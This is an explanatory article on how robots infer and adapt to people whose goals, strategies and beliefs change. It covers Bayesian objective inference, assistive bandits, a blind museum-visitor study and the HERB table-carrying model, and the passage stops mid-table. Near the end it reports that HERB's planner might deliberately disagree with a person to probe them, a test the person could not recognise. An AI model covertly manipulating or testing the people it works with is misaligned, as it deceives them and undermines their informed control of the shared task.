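# When people and robots adapt to each other: learning from a person whose goals and strategy change

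## Three things that can change in a person while a robot learns from them

Human-robot adaptation is the part of robotics that studies how people and robots change their behaviour when they work on a shared task, in settings from factory assembly and driving to care at home. Much of the research concerns robots that infer what a person wants from what the person does, because people find it hard to specify what they want precisely enough for a machine. Such a robot usually treats the person's goals as fixed while it learns. But people learn what the robot can do, start to rely on it or work around it, and sometimes end up wanting something different.

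Suppose a woman shares her kitchen with a robot arm that loads the dishwasher. For the first few days, she rinses each plate before putting it down beside the arm. A week later, she puts the plates down with sauce still on them.

She may no longer care whether plates go in rinsed, in which case her objective has changed. An objective (or reward function) is a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person or robot wants them. Or she may care as much as ever, but now let the plates pile up and rinse the whole stack after dinner. Her objective is then the same, but she has a new strategy (or policy), which is a rule for choosing actions. Or she may have come to think that the arm rinses the plates itself, in which case her belief about the robot has changed, and her strategy has changed with it.

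The arm should respond differently in each case: load the dirty plates, leave them until she comes back, or rinse them (or tell her if it can't). But its camera records the same dirty plate in the same place each time. Watching for longer helps somewhat. If the arm loads a dirty plate and she takes it out again, she probably still wants it rinsed, but she may have planned to rinse it later or expected the arm to do it.

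Her belief is especially hard to infer because it affects her actions only through her strategy. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built that structure into a controller for a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. Their model gives the driver a strategy, z, that can change from moment to moment, and a belief about the robot car, φ, that changes slowly between 0 (the car is assertive) and 1 (the car is defensive). A driver who expects the car to yield puts progress ahead of safety, and one who expects it to be assertive does the reverse. Because the driver's actions reflect φ only through z, the controller also uses the gap between the cars and their closing speed as separate evidence about φ.

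The z in this model is a list of weights on competing costs, such as lost progress and risk of collision. Many other researchers would call such a list an objective. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses "latent strategy" for a person's changing reward function, though the term usually means a hidden variable that summarises how a person is currently playing. The line between objective and strategy is therefore partly the modeller's choice, and a reader has to check what a variable does in the equations before relying on its name.

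### What the robot sees and what it must infer

Most of the models use the same mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the plates and the arm are. An action is something the robot or person can do in that state. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. The notation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩ of states, actions, transitions and rewards. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for what comes next.

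That frame assumes that the robot can see the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the robot instead receives observations that depend on the state and uses them to keep a probability for each state it might be in. *Mixed* observability lies between the two and suits work with people fairly well. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the state splits into a part x that the robot sees fully and a part y that it has to infer, each with its own transition rule. In the examples from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning under Mixed Observability* (2022), sensors can measure a robot's position accurately, whereas a person's trust, preferences and goals belong in the hidden part.

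In the kitchen, x represents the plates and the arm, and the designer chooses what y represents. If y includes only the woman's objective, the robot will attribute dirty plates to that objective, whatever the actual cause.

### How a robot infers an objective from behaviour

The standard method starts from a model of how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers many kinds of evidence about what someone wants, among them demonstrations, comparisons between two robot behaviours, a push on the robot's arm and a press of the off switch. They mostly score whole courses of behaviour. Applied to single actions, the formula is

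P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q_θ(s, a))

Here θ is a candidate objective, and Q_θ(s, a) is the reward the person can expect under that objective from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

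Bayes' rule then turns the model round. The robot begins with a prior probability P(θ) for each candidate objective and multiplies it by the probability of everything it has seen:

P(θ | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(θ) · P(a₁ | s₁, θ) · … · P(a_T | s_T, θ)

As an invented example, suppose β is 1, the effort of rinsing subtracts 1 from the value of doing it, and a clean plate is worth 3 to a woman who cares and nothing to a woman who doesn't. For the woman who cares, rinsing has a value of 2 and leaving the plate dirty has a value of 0, so she rinses with probability 0.88. For the woman who doesn't care, the values are −1 and 0, so she rinses with probability 0.27. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that the woman it is watching cares, seeing her rinse one plate raises that probability to 77%. Seeing her leave the plate dirty would instead lower it to 14%.

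The fixed-objective assumption, that all of a person's observed behaviour serves one unchanging objective, sits in the second formula, where the same θ appears in every factor. One consequence is easy to miss. A product comes out the same whatever the order of its factors, so ten rinsed plates followed by ten dirty ones lead the robot to exactly the conclusion it would draw from a random mixture of the twenty. Anyone looking at the first sequence would say that something happened in the middle. (How far wrong this can take a robot depends on the task, and simulations have put figures on it.)

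To calculate Q, the robot has to make a second assumption, about what the woman expects to follow from each action. Suppose she cares about clean plates but thinks the arm rinses them. She then expects leaving a plate dirty to get her a clean plate for no effort, which is worth 3, while rinsing it herself is worth 2, so she leaves it with probability 0.73. The woman who doesn't care leaves it with the same probability, so the robot could not tell the two women apart however many dirty plates it saw.

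Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied errors of this kind. In their simulated grid world, a standard method could not recover the objective of a user who misunderstood the controls, because it assumed the user understood them. It succeeded once it was given an estimate of the misunderstanding. They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and recovered a model of the controls that explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The method needs data from people doing tasks whose objectives are already known, preferably several tasks. With only one, it can explain any action by supposing that the user expects every move to turn out perfectly. It also treats the mistaken belief as fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practised and still finds the controls awkward, but much less so for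 someone in their first week with a robot.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no method can do without such assumptions altogether. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", meaning whatever turns wants into actions. Even an observer who knows the person's policy perfectly can fit any reward function to it by choosing a suitable planner. The woman may want clean plates and pursue them sensibly, want dirty plates and reliably choose the worst means of getting them, or want nothing and act from reflex. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. The observer therefore needs an assumption about the person that can't be learned from watching them, such as noisy rationality.

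This result applies even to people who never change, so it is not an objection to modelling change in particular. It means that a robot can tell a new objective from a new belief only if its designer has made some assumption about how each behaves. Mun and colleagues did this when they modelled the belief as changing slowly and the strategy as changing quickly.

### How common the fixed-objective assumption is

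Carroll and colleagues find that current methods for making AI systems act on people's preferences assume a single static reward function. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) report in *I've Changed My Mind* that most robotics work on inferring goals assumes the goal stays constant for the whole collaboration. They give the example of a mason on a noisy building site who switches from laying bricks to installing drywall when it starts to rain. A robot that keeps mixing mortar is then in the way, and it can learn of the change only by seeing the mason reach for drywall screws.

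Their own robot, which helps cook up to 30 recipes, keeps several lists of past actions that might still matter to the current dish. When none of the lists fits any recipe it has stored, it infers that the cook has switched dishes. This improves on assuming a constant goal, but it allows only the goal to change. The robot stores many ways of reaching each goal but not all of them, so if a cook makes the same stew in an unusual way, the robot could wrongly infer a switch. The assumption of a constant goal also persists in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), which assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and never change the task, and leaves changing goals to future work.

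Other researchers keep the objective fixed and let the person's knowledge of it grow. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that earlier methods assumed a policy that did not change over time, even when they allowed for human error. One of their models replaces the true reward in the noisy-rational formula with the person's current estimate of it, which approaches the truth as the person gains experience. For example, someone who has always had a taste for thrillers may try many films before discovering it, so their early choices are poor evidence of that taste.

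### Adaptation in one direction and in both

Adaptation is one-way when only the person or only the robot responds to the other, and mutual when both change their behaviour in response to each other during the interaction. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) treats all these cases as versions of one two-player game, in which the robot looks for the policy that earns it the most reward, given what it predicts the person will do.

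When the robot adapts to the person, its reward function is the person's, which it has to learn. Nikolaidis and colleagues did this with cross-training, a technique borrowed from human teams. In a virtual version of the task, the person and robot first play their own roles while the robot estimates the person's strategy. They then swap, and the person acts out the robot's part, which shows the robot what the person would like it to do. Swapping partly avoids the problem in the kitchen, because it gives the robot evidence about the person's objective that it would not get from watching them in their own role.

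When the person adapts to the robot, the person's strategy depends on what the robot has recently done, so the robot can influence that strategy through its actions. The robot has its own reward function, which may differ from the person's, and the designer gives it a model of how the person reacts. When the person and robot adapt to each other, the robot lacks part of that model. It has to estimate during the task how readily this particular person will change, and it revises its plan to match. The main example is the bounded-memory adaptation model, in which a person reacts only to the last few steps.

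A robot that ignores how people adapt to it can do well at first and then get worse. Mun and colleagues describe human drivers who learn that a hesitant robot car always gives way and then stop letting it merge.

Two reviews appear to give very different answers to how often researchers study adaptation on both sides. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) started with 373 database records, had 242 after removing duplicates, and selected 92 to be read in full. Of the 82 papers it finally classified, 69 (84%) concerned two-way adaptation, 5 concerned one-way adaptation, 4 concerned both kinds, and 4 did not specify. The review looked for two-way work, so the 84% doesn't measure how common such work is in the field. Papers labelled two-way also did not necessarily measure change on both sides. Of the 77 papers in the review's main table, 23 report no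 participants and another 15 had fewer than ten. One "two-way" entry is a simulation of a prosthetic leg with no human user.

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) has a wider scope, covering many kinds of AI systems as well as robots. Among the 50 works it covers, the AI system adapts to people in 8, people adapt to the AI system in 12, both adapt in 7, and neither adapts in 23. Only 11 follow the interaction beyond a single episode, so the 50 works offer little evidence about how a person changes over a week in the kitchen. Moghaddam and Alipour chose the works to cover the range of mechanisms, so 7 in 50 is not an exact estimate of how common mutual adaptation is. Seven is probably also too high as a count of experiments with a person and a robot, because it includes an AI mediator for group discussions and a theoretical account of whole populations.

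With so few studies, and such different uses of the same words, four questions help in comparing one case with another:

- What changes in the person: the objective, the strategy, the belief about the robot, or more than one of these?
- What does the robot know at the start? Its designer may have supplied the person's objective, a list of possible goals, or a full model of how the person reacts.
- What does the robot estimate as it goes along, and from what evidence?
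- Whose objective counts as success: the person's, the robot's, or one they share? If the robot's actions can change what the person wants, "the person's objective" may mean the old one or the new one, and somebody has to choose.

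## Helping someone who is still finding out what they want

A robot that assumes a person's objective is fixed ignores the order of their choices, so the longer the person behaved one way before changing, the longer the robot takes to notice.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen picks a dishwasher programme every evening, standard (A) or eco (B), and 80% of the time she picks the one she prefers. She picks A for ten evenings, then changes her mind and picks B every evening from then on.

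Someone who prefers A chooses A with probability 0.8, and someone who prefers B chooses A with probability 0.2, so each A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by 4, and each B divides them by 4. If a robot starts from even odds and assumes her objective is fixed, its odds after the ten As are 4¹⁰ to 1, or roughly a million to one. It then takes ten Bs to return the odds to even, and an eleventh to make B more likely.

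A second robot assumes that her preference has a 5% chance of flipping between one evening and the next. Let p be its probability that she prefers A. Before each new choice it adjusts p to allow for a flip,

p′ = 0.95 · p + 0.05 · (1 − p)

and then multiplies or divides the odds by 4 as before. After ten As, p is 98.3%. The adjustment lowers that to 93.5%, or odds of 14.3 to 1, and the first B cuts the odds to 3.6 to 1, which is 78%. The next adjustment lowers 78% to 75%, or about 3 to 1, and the second B cuts that to 0.76 to 1, which is 43%. This robot favours B after two evenings.

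The second robot's speed has two drawbacks. It can never be more than 98.3% sure, because at that level the nightly adjustment removes as much certainty as another A restores. It is also easy to mislead. A woman who never changes her mind still picks the other programme one evening in five, and two such slips in a row always make the robot favour the wrong programme. The chance of this happening at least once in twenty evenings is 49%. If the robot assumes a 1% chance of change instead, it needs three Bs in a row to switch, and the chance of three slips in a row in twenty evenings is 11%.

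The best setting therefore depends on how often people actually change. In *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015) derived the general form of this rule and found that people in two tasks learned the rate of change from experience, though imperfectly.

### Picking B because the robot keeps asking

Neither robot takes account of why she picks B. Suppose the arm suggests eco whenever she picks A, and after a while she picks B just to stop the suggestions, though she still prefers A. Both robots count each B as evidence that she prefers B, and the one that allows for change reaches that wrong conclusion sooner, after two evenings instead of eleven. If it then suggests eco more often because it believes she likes it, it will see her pick B more often.

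People sometimes accept suggestions for reasons other than liking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Asking people what they think doesn't entirely solve the problem. According to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, a person's rating of an item can shift towards what the system recommended beforehand, and the system then learns from the distorted rating.

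A robot can allow for this by modelling compliance separately from preference. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, assumed that a person follows a robot's advice with probability

t + (1 − t) · q

where t is the person's trust in the robot, between 0 and 1, and q is the probability that they would choose the advised option if they ignored the advice. Suppose t is 0.9. A woman who prefers B then follows the advice to pick B with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, and a woman who prefers A follows it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Each B after a suggestion now divides the odds by 1.07 instead of 4, so eleven of them only halve the million-to-one odds on A. A refusal keeps its full weight. She refuses with probability 0.08 if she prefers A and 0.02 if she prefers B, which is still a ratio of 4.

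This is only a partial remedy. The robot needs roughly the right value of t, and if it sets t too low, it will again mistake compliance for preference. The adaptability α has a similar role in shared physical tasks. The formula also doesn't cover the case where the woman starts picking eco to avoid conflict and a month later finds that she likes it. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that behaviour can lead to a new preference in this way.

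### When a fixed objective is good enough

Bhat and colleagues used that formula in a University of Michigan study where the fixed-objective approach did rather well. The 54 students played a video game as a soldier searching a town for gunmen, with 40 sites in each mission. At each site, a drone recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but a soldier who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health. The students had to trade health against time, and they differed in how much they cared about each.

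Each student played with three versions of the drone. One assumed that the student shared its priorities. Another estimated the student's priorities from their choices but kept pursuing its own, and the third adopted the priorities it had estimated. Both versions that estimated a student's priorities treated them as constant throughout a mission.

For 24 of the students, the drone started with no information about what people tend to care about. Their trust in it, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.65 when it adopted their priorities, 0.45 when it learned their priorities but kept its own, and 0.42 when it learned nothing. When it adopted their priorities, they also followed its advice at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the other versions, and felt less frustrated.

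The other 30 students got a drone whose starting estimate came from earlier players of the same game. Their trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for every version. They were slightly less willing to rely on the adopting version than on the one that learned nothing, perhaps because its small adjustments made it harder to predict.

The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* reports that team performance also improved, but in the group without a good starting estimate, the rise in the performance score from 45.9 to 51.6 was not statistically significant. The students' own impression of how well they had done did rise significantly.

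Learning a fixed objective is therefore useful when the person already knows their priorities, those priorities last long enough for the robot to learn them, and the robot has no good estimate to begin with. It probably also helps that the game had only two priorities and yes-or-no advice. The stakes matter too, since in later simulations *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found that matching the person's priorities was important for trust when the overall risk was high. Bhat told the university that the next step was to stop assuming that preferences stay the same.

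### The assistive bandit

Someone who has owned a dishwasher for three days may not yet know which programme they prefer and will find out by trying them, whereas a student choosing between health and time can say which matters more. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) worked out when a robot can help someone who is still learning their own preferences.

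A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem about learning by trial and error, and its name comes from slot machines. A player faces several options, or "arms". Each pays out at random around an average that the player doesn't know, so the player has to divide the available rounds between trying arms out and using the best one found so far. In the assistive version, a robot stands between the player and the arms, and every round has three steps:

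1. The person asks for an arm, based on which arms the robot has pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The robot pulls an arm, which need not be the one the person asked for. It knows all the requests and all the pulls, but none of the payoffs.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the payoff.

The pair tries to keep regret low, meaning the reward it loses by not pulling the best arm every time:

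regret = Σ (μ* − μ_a)

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, μ_a is the average payoff of the arm pulled in a given round, and the sum runs over all rounds. The averages never change, so the person's objective stays fixed while their knowledge of it, and with it their strategy, changes.

If the person already knew the best arm and asked for it more often than any other, the robot could pull whichever arm they had requested most. On average, it would make only a finite number of mistakes, however long the game went on. The same rule can fail when the person is still learning. Say the woman knows what the standard programme does, tries eco once, and gets streaky glasses. She goes back to standard, which teaches her nothing more about eco, and the robot counts her requests and keeps running standard. Chan and colleagues proved that when a learner always asks for what looks best so far,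 a robot using this rule can keep choosing the worse option forever.

The pair can avoid the trap if the person requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm, which is a fairly mild condition. The robot can then use some rounds, fewer and fewer over time, to pull each arm regardless of what the person requests. In the remaining rounds, it pulls the arm they have requested most. The extra trials correct the person's estimates, the requests settle on the best arm, and the average regret per round falls to zero. But this guarantee covers only the long run, and the person may get many poor results, such as streaky glasses, before then.

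### Why a better learner can be a worse partner

Chan and colleagues found that people who learn well alone don't always do best with a robot's help. The exception was a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, for arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. A person using it asks for the same arm again if it just gave a 1, and otherwise asks for one of the others at random.

This strategy works poorly for a person acting alone, because they abandon the best arm every time it fails, however much experience they have. But a robot helping them knows which arm it just pulled, so a request for the same arm means that the arm gave a reward, and a request for another means that it didn't. The robot can therefore reconstruct every reward from the requests and play the optimal strategy for an ordinary bandit as if it had seen the rewards itself. A more careful learner bases each request on a long history,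 so a single request may reveal little about the last reward.

Chan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every strategy. If the robot is to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, the person's requests must carry at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With four arms and an error rate of 10%, that comes to 0.8 bits.

To test these results, the researchers trained a neural network to assist simulated people in a bandit task with four arms and 50 rounds. Each round gave a reward of 1 or 0. They then compared each person's total reward with what that person got alone.

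| How the simulated person learns | Change in reward if the robot models the learning correctly | Change if the robot assumes the person knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the best arm so far, with 10% of choices random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: asks for each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: favours arms that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
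| Gittins index: close to optimal alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the robot's help, the win-stay-lose-shift player had a regret of 3.5, almost as low as the Gittins player's 3.2 without help. The Gittins player did worse with a robot that had a correct model of the player, because the robot was imperfectly trained. A robot that just obeyed would not have increased that player's regret. In four of the five cases, the player did worse with a robot that assumed the person already knew the best arm than with no robot.

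A robot can also do harm if it relies on a wrong theory of how people learn. A robot trained for the Gittins player made most of the other players worse off, though one trained for the player in the first row helped all four of the weaker learners. No people took part in these tests, and nobody knows which row of the table, if any, describes the woman in the kitchen.

### Learning from learners after 2019

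Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, extended the idea from single choices to tasks with several steps, and found that a learner can reveal more about their preferences than an expert. In their simplest example, two actions lead to an apple or a banana. If the outcome is random, an expert knows that both actions are equivalent, so their choice reveals nothing. A learner who doesn't know this yet tends to repeat an action after getting the fruit they like and switch after getting the other.

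The robot has to account for the fact that the person is still learning. Giles and Chan also simulated a grid world with 25 possible objectives, where the robot initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. When the robot assumed that a learner had a settled strategy, that probability had barely risen after 181 attempts at the task. Errors about the details of the learning were less serious. For one kind of learner, the robot gave the true objective a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings they tried. *Human irrationality* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about systematic biases. If the robot models these biases correctly, it can learn more from a biased person's behaviour than from a perfectly rational person's, but if it treats them as random noise, it can do worse than if it ignored the behaviour altogether.

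Other researchers try to infer the objective from how a strategy changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward function that explains each update to the learner's strategy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) does this when the observer must also estimate the strategy from behaviour. The learners in that work are algorithms solving simple motion-planning problems, and their updates are probably much more regular than a person's.

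In Yao, Li and colleagues' *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), the user can only accept or reject what a system recommends. The user accepts anything that might still turn out to be best, so the system learns little from an acceptance, while a rejection means that something else is clearly better. The system can still find the user's best option, but the number of recommendations it needs grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of error. If the system could see how much the user enjoyed each item, the number would grow with log(1/δ). Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many recommendations instead of about twice as many.

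*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) studies a robot that can see the payoffs and helps a person who avoids risk. If the risk aversion is known, the robot can cancel it out and choose options with higher expected payoffs. Whether it should is less clear, because a person who dislikes gambling may regard the caution as part of what they want.

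All these bandit models assume that average payoffs stay fixed. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on real people. Online workers read comics from five series and rated each comic from 1 to 9. Two groups saw the same number of comics from each series, but in different orders. For one series, the average rating differed by 0.57 points between the groups (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), although the session took less than half an hour. So how much people enjoyed a comic depended partly on what they had read before it. An assistant that finds someone's favourite and then offers nothing else could make them tire of it.

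### Six blind visitors and a guide robot

Longer studies of people getting used to a real robot are rare. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) followed six blind people, one of whom had some remaining sight, as they walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot. Each participant walked for about an hour once a week for three weeks. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves or press a button that made the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or "Excuse me, please help me". The researchers staged some of the blockages with actors, without telling the participants, and ordinary visitors caused the rest.

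The main measure was how often participants let the robot do the talking. Hata and colleagues give percentages, which they describe as shares of all obstacle alerts. But the figures fit together only as shares of the occasions on which the participant did something about the obstacle, which gives these counts:

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
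| P2 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 25 of 27 |
| P3 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| P5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 11 |

Much of the change was in P1's strategy. He had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people, and in the first week he did all the asking himself. In the second week the museum was noisy and his voice often didn't carry, so he used the robot's voice. In the third week he mostly went back to his own. His wish for independence seems to have stayed the same. A robot that allowed for changes in preference but didn't measure noise might have inferred that he changed his mind twice.

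Participants also got better at deciding when to act. P2's belief about the robot changed as she came to understand that its small back-and-forth movements meant it was looking for a way round, so she waited.

The evidence for a change in preference comes from the ratings, in which participants increasingly agreed over the three weeks that it was better for the robot to ask people to move (p = 0.0016) and to ask for help (p = 0.0014). But someone could agree because they like having the robot speak for them or because they have noticed that it is louder, and several participants gave the second reason. P5 is the best candidate for a real change in preference, because he said he had grown used to the robot, trusted it more, and preferred to leave these exchanges to it. Participants' confidence in deciding how to act showed no reliable change (p = 0.33).

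P5 and P6 let the robot speak for them far more often two weeks after their first session, so a first session can be a poor guide to what someone will do later. Six participants are too few to show how common this is, or to support the three personality types that Hata and colleagues propose, which would average two people each. There was no comparison group, and the obstacles, the crowds and (in the second week) the floor of the museum changed between sessions. Before giving their views in the second and third weeks, participants heard their earlier answers and had to say whether they had changed their minds, which may have encouraged them to report a change.

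The guide robot did not learn, so only its users adapted. This may have been lucky for P5. After his first week, a robot using the 80% rule from the dishwasher example would have calculated odds of 64 to 1 that he preferred to speak for himself. If it had then stopped offering to speak for him, he would not have had the chance to find out in his second week that he liked having it do so.

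## Carrying a table: estimating whether a person will follow the robot's plan

The museum visitors could ignore the guide robot's offer to speak for them, but other tasks stop until the person and the robot agree. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) studied one such task, in which a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) extended the work with more experiments.

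The robot, HERB, can drive around and handle objects. HERB and the person have to turn the table before leaving the room. If they turn it clockwise, HERB ends up facing the door, so its forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the exit. If they turn it anticlockwise, HERB faces the room and can't see the exit properly. The person doesn't know about the sensor and would rather turn the table anticlockwise. The table rotates a little when both turn it the same way and stays where it is when they turn it opposite ways.

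HERB could keep turning clockwise until the person gives up, but people may lose trust in a robot that never yields, and then stop using it. It could follow the person every time, but the pair would then use the worse plan whenever the person doesn't know what the robot needs. Nikolaidis and colleagues wanted a robot that leads when the person is willing to follow and otherwise gives way. HERB can't tell in advance whether a person will follow, so it has to estimate this from a few turns of the table.

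### Modes, memory and adaptability

The bounded-memory adaptation model (BAM) starts from a list of modes. A mode is a complete way of doing the task, including both the person's actions and the robot's. The table task has two modes, clockwise and anticlockwise, so a single turn shows which one someone is following. The designer can write the list by hand, as in this case, or derive it from recordings of people doing the task.

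In the model, the person looks back over only the last k steps and takes the robot's mode to be the one it followed most often. The same rule gives the person's own mode. With k = 3, a robot that turned clockwise twice and anticlockwise once counts as following the clockwise mode. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's proposal that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. Nikolaidis and colleagues think the model suits fast tasks with clear steps, but they expect it to work less well for games like poker, where players think about a long history and about what the others believe.

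If the two modes differ, the person adopts the robot's mode at the next step with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and keeps their own with probability 1 − α. Someone with α = 0 never switches, someone with α = 1 always switches at the next step, and someone with α = 0.5 is equally likely to switch or keep their own mode each time.

The model also includes a small probability, ε, that the person acts in a way that fits neither their own mode nor the robot's. When this happens, the robot does not change its estimate of α. With only two modes, it can happen only when the pair already agree and the person suddenly turns the other way. Without ε, such a turn would have zero probability, and the robot could not update its estimate after one.

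BAM doesn't include the reason a person switches to the robot's plan. The person may have decided that the robot knows better, or may just want to finish the job, and both count as adaptability. So for the woman with the dishwasher, the model covers changes in her strategy but not in her objective or her belief about the robot.

### What a refusal tells the robot

HERB considers five possible values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and initially gives each a probability of 20%. It learns nothing the first time the two turn opposite ways, because the person had not yet seen what the robot would do. If the person turns anticlockwise again on the next turn, they have refused to follow, and HERB multiplies the probability of each α by 1 − α. If they turn clockwise, it multiplies the probability of each α by α. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

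| α | At the start | After one refusal | After two refusals | After one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The mean in the bottom row is also HERB's estimate of the probability that the person will switch at the next step. One refusal halves this estimate. A second refusal lowers it by less, because HERB already assigns a higher probability to refusal after the first.

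This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in learning an objective, with α in place of θ. Because HERB treats α as fixed for the whole task, it too ignores the order of what it sees. A value that falls to zero also stays there. If a person who would never knowingly give way clicks the wrong button once, HERB can no longer conclude that their α is 0, however often they refuse afterwards. (Nikolaidis and colleagues also had people repeat the task, to see how stable adaptability is.)

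### When to insist and when to give in

A simplified example shows how HERB uses the estimate. Suppose that leaving the room the robot's way is worth 10 and the person's way is worth 7, and that each step of delay multiplies the outcome's value by 0.92. These numbers are invented, though Nikolaidis and colleagues used similar ones in a later version of the task (20 and 15, with a discount of 0.9).

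HERB can give in now, which is worth 7. Or it can insist for one more step. By the end of that step, the person has either switched, which is worth 10, or refused again, in which case HERB gives in and the outcome is worth 7. If m is the mean of its estimate of α, insisting is worth

0.92 · (10m + 7(1 − m))

After one refusal, m is 0.25 and insisting is worth 7.13, so HERB insists. A second refusal lowers m to 0.17 and the value of insisting to 6.90, so HERB gives in. The break-even point is m = 0.20. Looking further ahead doesn't change the decision, because a third refusal would lower m again and make another attempt even less worthwhile.

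How long HERB persists depends heavily on numbers the designer chooses. With a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.92, it would give in only after three refusals. If its own way were worth 8 instead of 10, it would give in without trying it.

The full problem is harder than the toy problem because the table needs several turns, and each turn can reveal something about the person. Nikolaidis and colleagues modeled it as a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP). The visible part of the state is the table's orientation and the modes that the person and robot followed in each of the last three steps, which gives 734 possibilities. The hidden part is α. With five values of α, the problem has 5 × 734 = 3,670 states, which is small for the program they used, an approximate solver that can handle hundreds of thousands. The program computes the policy beforehand, so during the task HERB only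 has to look up the best action for its current estimate of α, watch what the person does, and update the estimate.

In simulated runs, HERB switched to the person's plan after two steps when the person had α = 0. A person with α = 1 switched to HERB's plan after one step, and one with α = 0.75 took a little longer.

Because the planner accounts for what HERB could learn, it can also have HERB disagree with someone just to see how they react. In the table task, HERB always began by turning its own way, which both followed its plan and showed how the person would react. But Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in a longer task, such as carrying a table across a room and then down a narrow corridor, the robot might disagree wherever doing so would hinder the task least, even if the person is already doing that part in the best way. The person would have no way of knowing that this was a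 test.

### Why HERB looks back three steps

With two modes and two partners, each extra step of memory multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so the planning problem grows quickly. A longer memory also makes the robot slower to react when a person changes. Nikolaidis and colleagues tried a memory of one step, which takes the least computation, in a pilot with 30 people.

It went wrong in the way that two pedestrians do when they meet on a narrow pavement and both step aside in the same direction. This happened in 23% of the runs, and some participants were very unhappy with the robot. A typical run went as follows:

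| Step | Person turns | HERB turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anticlockwise | clockwise |
| 2 | anticlockwise | clockwise |
| 3 | clockwise | anticlockwise |
| 4 | anticlockwise | |

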